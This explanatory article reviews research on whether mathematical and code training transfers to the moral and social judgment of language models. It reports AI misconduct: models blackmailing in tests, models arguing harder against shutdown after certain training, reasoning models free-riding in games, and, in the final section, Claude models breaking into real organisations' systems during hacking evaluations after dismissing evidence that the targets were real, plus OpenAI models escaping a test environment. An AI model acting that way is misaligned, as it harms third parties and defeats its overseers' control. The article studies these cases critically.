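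Kutasov and colleagues tested their own company's models, largely with their own methods, and acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations. They found that training on temptations like those in the test did not make the model behave better in a broader audit, and they warn that such training may stop the tested misbehavior without fixing the underlying problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations of this kind, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The advice experiment is therefore better evidence that wide transfer is possible than that developers can rely on it.

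### From boxed answers in mathematics to other questions

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether stating a reason for a habit helps a model carry it over to other kinds of question. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it non-mathematical questions, such as what to give someone as a present. It boxed only 10.3% of its answers to these questions, so it had mostly learned the habit as part of mathematics.

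The researchers repeated the training, but began each answer with a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box. The model now boxed 94.5% of its answers to questions outside mathematics. It still boxed 97.4% of them when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training signal. The added sentence is more a general policy than a reason, because it doesn't explain why anyone would want a box.

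De la Fuente and Conmy also tried sentences that had nothing to do with boxes. With "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model boxed 62.5% of its answers outside mathematics. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. Perhaps the model learned to open every answer with the same sentence, which then acted as a cue for whatever had followed it in training. Much of the transfer did not require a relevant statement, which is a reason for caution about attributing the results of other experiments to the content of an explanation.

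The same team found that explanations can strengthen bad traits as well as good ones. Models trained on answers that explained why animal suffering matters showed more concern for animals than models trained on similar recommendations with only practical reasons. But models also argued harder against being shut down when their training answers explained why the models' continued existence mattered.

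Conduct learned in this way can be fragile. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models from Li's project that had learned to avoid harmful actions in fictional tests, and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model that had learned only from example answers lost 88% of its improvement, while the one that had first been trained on documents about the intended values lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Even training that shows no bad conduct may therefore weaken earlier moral training.

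## Tests of released models

Most experiments so far used small models or gave larger ones a little extra training. Released models have been trained on far more mathematics and code. If such training improves moral and social judgment in general, the released models that are best at mathematics and code should tend to have the best judgment too. A correlation would not prove that the training caused the better judgment, but the lack of one would make the claim harder to believe.

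### Moral analysis and mathematics scores

*MoReBench* is the largest search for such a link. In about three-fifths of its 1,000 scenarios, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the others, an AI must decide what to do, such as whether to bend the reporting rules so that sick children get scarce medicine. Experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario.

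A response satisfies a positive criterion by doing what it describes, and a negative one by avoiding what it describes. The score is then:

score = 100 × total weight of satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

The weights count without their minus signs. Suppose a letting agent asks whether he may stall a tenant past a deadline, and there are four criteria: noticing that the tenant will lose her right to object (+3), mentioning the agent's duty to his employer (+2), suggesting a practical way forward (+2) and recommending that he mislead her (−3). A response that does the first and third and avoids the last scores 100 × (3 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 80. (The formula printed in the paper would give the worst response −100, not 0, so this version follows the paper's description in words.)

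The researchers scored the thinking traces of 14 reasoning models on half the scenarios. They compared these scores with the models' results on competition mathematics, programming, a wide-ranging exam of expert knowledge, and a ranking based on users' votes. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers concluded that the other tests cannot predict how well a model reasons about moral cases.

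That is too strong for 14 models. The standard way to find the uncertainty in a correlation r is to convert it to another scale, add and subtract the margin of error, and convert back:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.22 for r = 0.216

margin = 1.96 / √(14 − 3) = 0.59

The 95% interval for z runs from −0.37 to 0.81, or correlations from about −0.36 to 0.67. The lowest correlation, −0.245, has an interval from about −0.69 to 0.33. So the results are compatible with a fairly strong positive link, no link, or a moderate negative one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 14 models came from five developers and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

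The models also covered a narrow range. All were reasoning models from about the same time, and most were very good at mathematics. Testing such similar models could miss a link between mathematical ability and moral or social judgment, even if there was a clear one across a wider range of models.

Another problem is that the researchers could read the full thinking traces of the six open models, but for the eight closed ones they usually had only summaries. A summary leaves things out, and the grader can't give credit for a point it doesn't contain. These were the average shares of criteria that the models satisfied:

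| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other (logical process) | 47.9% |
| Helping the person to act | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical process, but the 14 results it lists average 47.9%. In those results, the closed models averaged 42% and the open models 55%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its results in mathematics and programming competitions, scored only 26.9%. In a case about an AI chess tutor, its trace did not connect pupils' reliance on the tutor with how they might play in their next tournament. The researchers take this as a sign that skill in logic does not easily transfer to moral cases. They may be right, but Gemini could have made the connection in a passage that the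 summary left out.

In a smaller set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason according to a particular moral theory. They did best with Kant's ethics of duty (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), and worse with Aristotle's ethics of virtue (58.0%) and David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%). The weaker result with Gauthier is somewhat surprising for models with so much mathematical training, because he derives morality from rational bargaining and uses more mathematics than the others. The researchers suggest that models do better with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more.

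### Whether the criteria were too strict

Zhu and Lazar dispute that the models were bad at moral reasoning. The criteria that models wrote themselves covered most of the experts' points, and Zhu and Lazar traced the lower scores for ordinary answers partly to the wording of the experts' criteria.

According to the instructions for *MoReBench*, each criterion should describe a single thing that most good responses would include. Many criteria didn't follow this. For example, one might require a solution to be both "suitable and humane", or require a response to mention a consideration and explain how it affects the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public scenarios and rewrite those that were too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with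 each model gaining between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

One worry is that GPT-5.4 helped to create the test and was then scored on it. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since its gain of 19.6 points was only slightly above the average. A more serious worry is that a general criterion is easier to satisfy than a specific one, so scores would probably have risen even if the experts had been right to ask for more. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody has given people the same task. Without that comparison, a score of 60 or 90 doesn't show whether a model reasons better or worse than a person.

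Zhu and Lazar obtained their most useful result on the question of mathematics before changing any criteria. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, scored 69.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.2. The two must differ greatly in mathematical ability, so a narrow range can't explain why their moral scores are so close. This supports the view that the score has little to do with mathematical ability. But the test may also be too easy to show what a stronger model does better. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that it uses structured cases, and that a model could do well on them and still fail where it has to work out for itself what matters.

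### Reasons and choices

A model could also learn to write impressive moral explanations without using them to decide anything. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect it is common. They think training on human feedback teaches models the language of rights and dignity because human raters like that language.

Kasat and colleagues cite, as part of their evidence, that the models' reasoning hardly changed from one dilemma to another. The average stage on Kohlberg's scale was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for stealing food, and the other four dilemmas fell in between. They argue that a system that gives the same output for different problems isn't reasoning about them. But the similarity was in the kind of reason the models gave, not in their answers, and a person with settled principles would also score consistently.

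The researchers acknowledge that their argument may be circular, since the top stages on Kohlberg's scale closely resemble what human-feedback training rewards. The models that graded the answers had also been trained this way. Answers with denser vocabulary and more complex sentences also scored higher, much as people have preferred lower-stage arguments when these were worded more elaborately.

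The sample includes Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained especially for programming. It used fewer moral terms than the general models, but its average stage was 5.33. DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, also averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, another Qwen model of about the same size as the Coder, averaged 5.00. Heavy training on code doesn't seem to have raised or lowered the model's average stage much.

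DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the smallest gap between the reasons they gave and the actions they chose, while medium-sized models had the largest. This is the result most favourable to reasoning models, and training in long reasoning may make a model's choices fit its reasons better. But the two models were also among the largest, so size could explain their smaller gap.

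### Keeping track of what people believe

Tests of social judgment have given conflicting results about reasoning models. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. They used three sets of questions about mental states. In HiToM, people enter a room, move an object and leave one by one, and the model may have to say where one person thinks that another thinks the object is. The hardest questions have four such layers. ToMATO asks what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, wishes, emotions and intentions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the reasoning model second in each pair:

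| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without and with thinking | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B without and with thinking | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

The reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO. On HiToM, they did better in two pairs and worse in two. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully transfer to social reasoning, and that long thinking can be harmful. Most of DeepSeek R1's mistakes on HiToM came in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. On the same benchmark, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3% when the researchers raised its thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest.

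A simpler explanation for much of this may be that R1 often reached the length limit before it could answer. The researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens wherever the setting was adjustable. A token of English averages about four characters, so a response would reach the limit at roughly 8,000 characters, which is where R1's mistakes cluster.

Another experiment by Gong and colleagues fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without thinking. They see this as evidence that the model had been thinking too much, but the score would also have risen if the model had been failing to finish.

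Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better on HiToM without a list of possible answers. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. They suggest that, when given a list, the models look for reasons to choose one of the options instead of working out the answer. Going through 15 options also uses many tokens. The token limit explains the ToMATO results less well, because the mistakes there were less concentrated in long responses. Some of the reasoning models' disadvantage on ToMATO may be real, though it was never more than six percentage points.

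de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave several models classic psychological tests and found that nearly all the scores were close to perfect, including those of Claude with its thinking switched off. To find a difference, they wrote new versions of simple problems with a detail changed. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without thinking answered that he would believe the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why.

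On the 14 changed problems, Claude earned 10 points with thinking and 7 without it. The difference came from six problems on which Claude got half marks without thinking. It is small, but it is in the same direction as the other results that de Haan and colleagues collected from earlier work, in which reasoning models mostly did better. They interpret the advantage as greater reliability in finding answers that the models could already reach, not as a new kind of social reasoning.

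Thinking did not help with every change. In one problem, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In the classic version, the object is hidden inside something, so the person who returns looks in the wrong place. Here the flower seems to be in plain view, so Adu should see at once that it has moved. Claude wrote in its thinking that this was "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, which was wrong.

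The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that reasoning helps on some social questions and not on others, and the evidence for harm comes largely from a setup that may have cut the models' output short. Neither provides much evidence about training on mathematics, though. Qwen3-8B has the same parameters, and so the same mathematical training, whether its thinking is on or off. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the effect of writing out a chain of thought, not the effect of mathematical training.

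Reasoning models still did much worse than human experts on harder questions. For *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 800 questions designed so that shortcuts would fail, for example by making it easy to overlook that someone couldn't see an event. Human experts answered about 87% correctly, while o3 and DeepSeek R1 both scored below 61%. Both models had scored 87% or more on an easier public test.

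Wu and colleagues then trained two small models with RL on 700 of the questions. They rewarded each step of social reasoning, such as noticing a cue and interpreting it, as well as the final answer. Across eight tests of social reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model did better overall than DeepSeek R1, a vastly larger model with far more training in mathematics. Six of the tests were unrelated to the training questions. The tests were all multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show that the model would treat anyone better. But training on a few hundred hard social questions seems to have done more to improve answers to social questions than a great deal of training in mathematics.

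### Games with shared money

Economic games show what a model chooses as well as what it understands. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them all to a group project. The project doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the four, including anyone who gave nothing:

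payoff = points kept + 2 × total contributions / 4

If everyone contributes, each player ends with 2 × 400 / 4 = 200 points. If one player keeps her points while the other three contribute, she gets 100 + 2 × 300 / 4 = 250 and they get 150 each. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 100. A player earns 50 points more by keeping her points, whatever the others do, but the group does best if everyone contributes.

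Li and Shirado ran the game 100 times with each model. They also used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, which double when given. In the dictator game, the model decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Models | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
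|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 49.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% | 3% | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23% | 3% | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 93% | 96% | 32.1 |

The reasoning version was less generous in every pair and every game, but by very different amounts. Gemini went from always contributing to almost never contributing, while Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek V3 kept its points most of the time even without reasoning. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain why models keep their points.

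However, thinking has an effect separate from training. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut the rate by more than half. The model was the same in both cases, so its training can't explain the change. In one trial, its last reasoning step was to protect its own interest, although it hadn't been instructed to.

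Over ten rounds, groups of four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four copies of o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be the group's gain over the points it received, a gain that could not have exceeded 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and the group as a whole did worse.

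*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which models could reward or punish each other. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and contributed as many as it liked. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them out. Players could also join a group with sanctions, where each had another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another player one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

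If all seven players joined that group, contributed everything and used no sanctions, each would end the round with 1.6 × 140 / 7 + 20 = 52 tokens. If nobody contributed, each would have 20 + 20 = 40. But players got back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, of each token they contributed, so a player who thought only of the current round had good reason to contribute nothing.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 tokens or fewer |
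|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

People in the experiment this one was based on contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. The reasoning models contributed less than the other models, as in Li and Shirado's games. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, which counts against the idea, suggested by the title *Corrupted by Reasoning*, that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, so this trend could be an accident.

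### Whether keeping the points is a mistake

These results show poor judgment only if contributing was the better choice, which isn't obvious. Li and Shirado told the models they were in a study, gave the rules and asked for a choice. They didn't state the aim, and they said that everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, was uncertain. Someone asked to play a game with points is usually expected to try to win them. A model that interprets the instructions this way and keeps its points has done the arithmetic correctly. Economics students, who learn the same analysis, also cooperate less in such games, though selection may explain much of the difference.

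On the other hand, the game's instructions never mentioned earning as much as possible for oneself, yet o1-mini justified giving nothing by writing that this would "maximize my own payoff". Someone who joins a group project and assumes, without being told, that the point is to get as much out of the others as possible has misunderstood something about other people. Users should worry if a model fills gaps in its instructions this way, because real instructions nearly always have gaps.

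The repeated games make it harder to explain o1's choices as self-interest. Four copies of o1 ended up with far fewer points than four copies of GPT-4o, so even a player who cares only about points should want to be in the more generous group. But a single player can't make its group generous, and in a mixed group o1 still earned more than its partners. o1 also didn't know how many rounds there would be.

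GPT-4o's generosity isn't clearly good judgment either. It contributed 96% of the time in a game with players it knew nothing about, and it may have learned only that contributing sounds nice. A better test would tell the same model in one game that it is playing for itself, in another that it is managing a charity's money, and in a third that it should do what is fairest to everyone. A model with good judgment should play these games differently, and should perhaps ask what the points are for when nobody tells it. The models in both studies are also several generations old, and newer ones may play differently.

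### Near-perfect mathematics and real break-ins

By late 2026, few mathematics tests were still difficult for the best models. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

In the same months, highly capable models made serious mistakes about their own situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search of 141,000 test transcripts missed a fourth case, which came to light later, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

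The circumstances partly excuse the models. In its September assessment of the four cases, Anthropic explained that it had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. It had also switched off the hacking safeguards that its released models have, as is usual in such tests. But the models came across evidence that their targets were real, discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged this reckless, though it found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

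This is close to what one would fear from the letting agency's model. Breaking into a company's systems takes a lot of technical skill, and the models had it. It takes a different ability to stop and ask whether the company might be real and, if so, whether someone would be harmed. A person with much less programming skill might well have stopped. These cases, which involved real systems instead of written dilemmas, show that a model can have great formal ability and still judge badly.

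Four cases in 141,000 transcripts would be about one in 35,000, but that doesn't show how often models make this mistake, because in most of those tests they probably never met a real target and so had no chance to make it. The FrontierMath score is also for a different company's model. OpenAI's models are not obviously more careful, since Anthropic notes that several of them broke out of a test environment in July.

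The cases also don't show which kind of training was responsible. Claude's developers trained it on mathematics and code, but also on ordinary text, conversations and long tasks in which it had to keep going until it succeeded. Any of these could have taught it to trust its instructions too much or to put the task first. The models might have been even more reckless without the mathematics. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in how much mathematics and code they were trained on, as in the controlled fine-tuning experiments, and put both through the same faulty test.

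Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently. METR will have at least eight weeks, wide access to transcripts and permission to question employees about confidential matters. The investigation may show why the models dismissed the evidence, but not what they would have done with different training.
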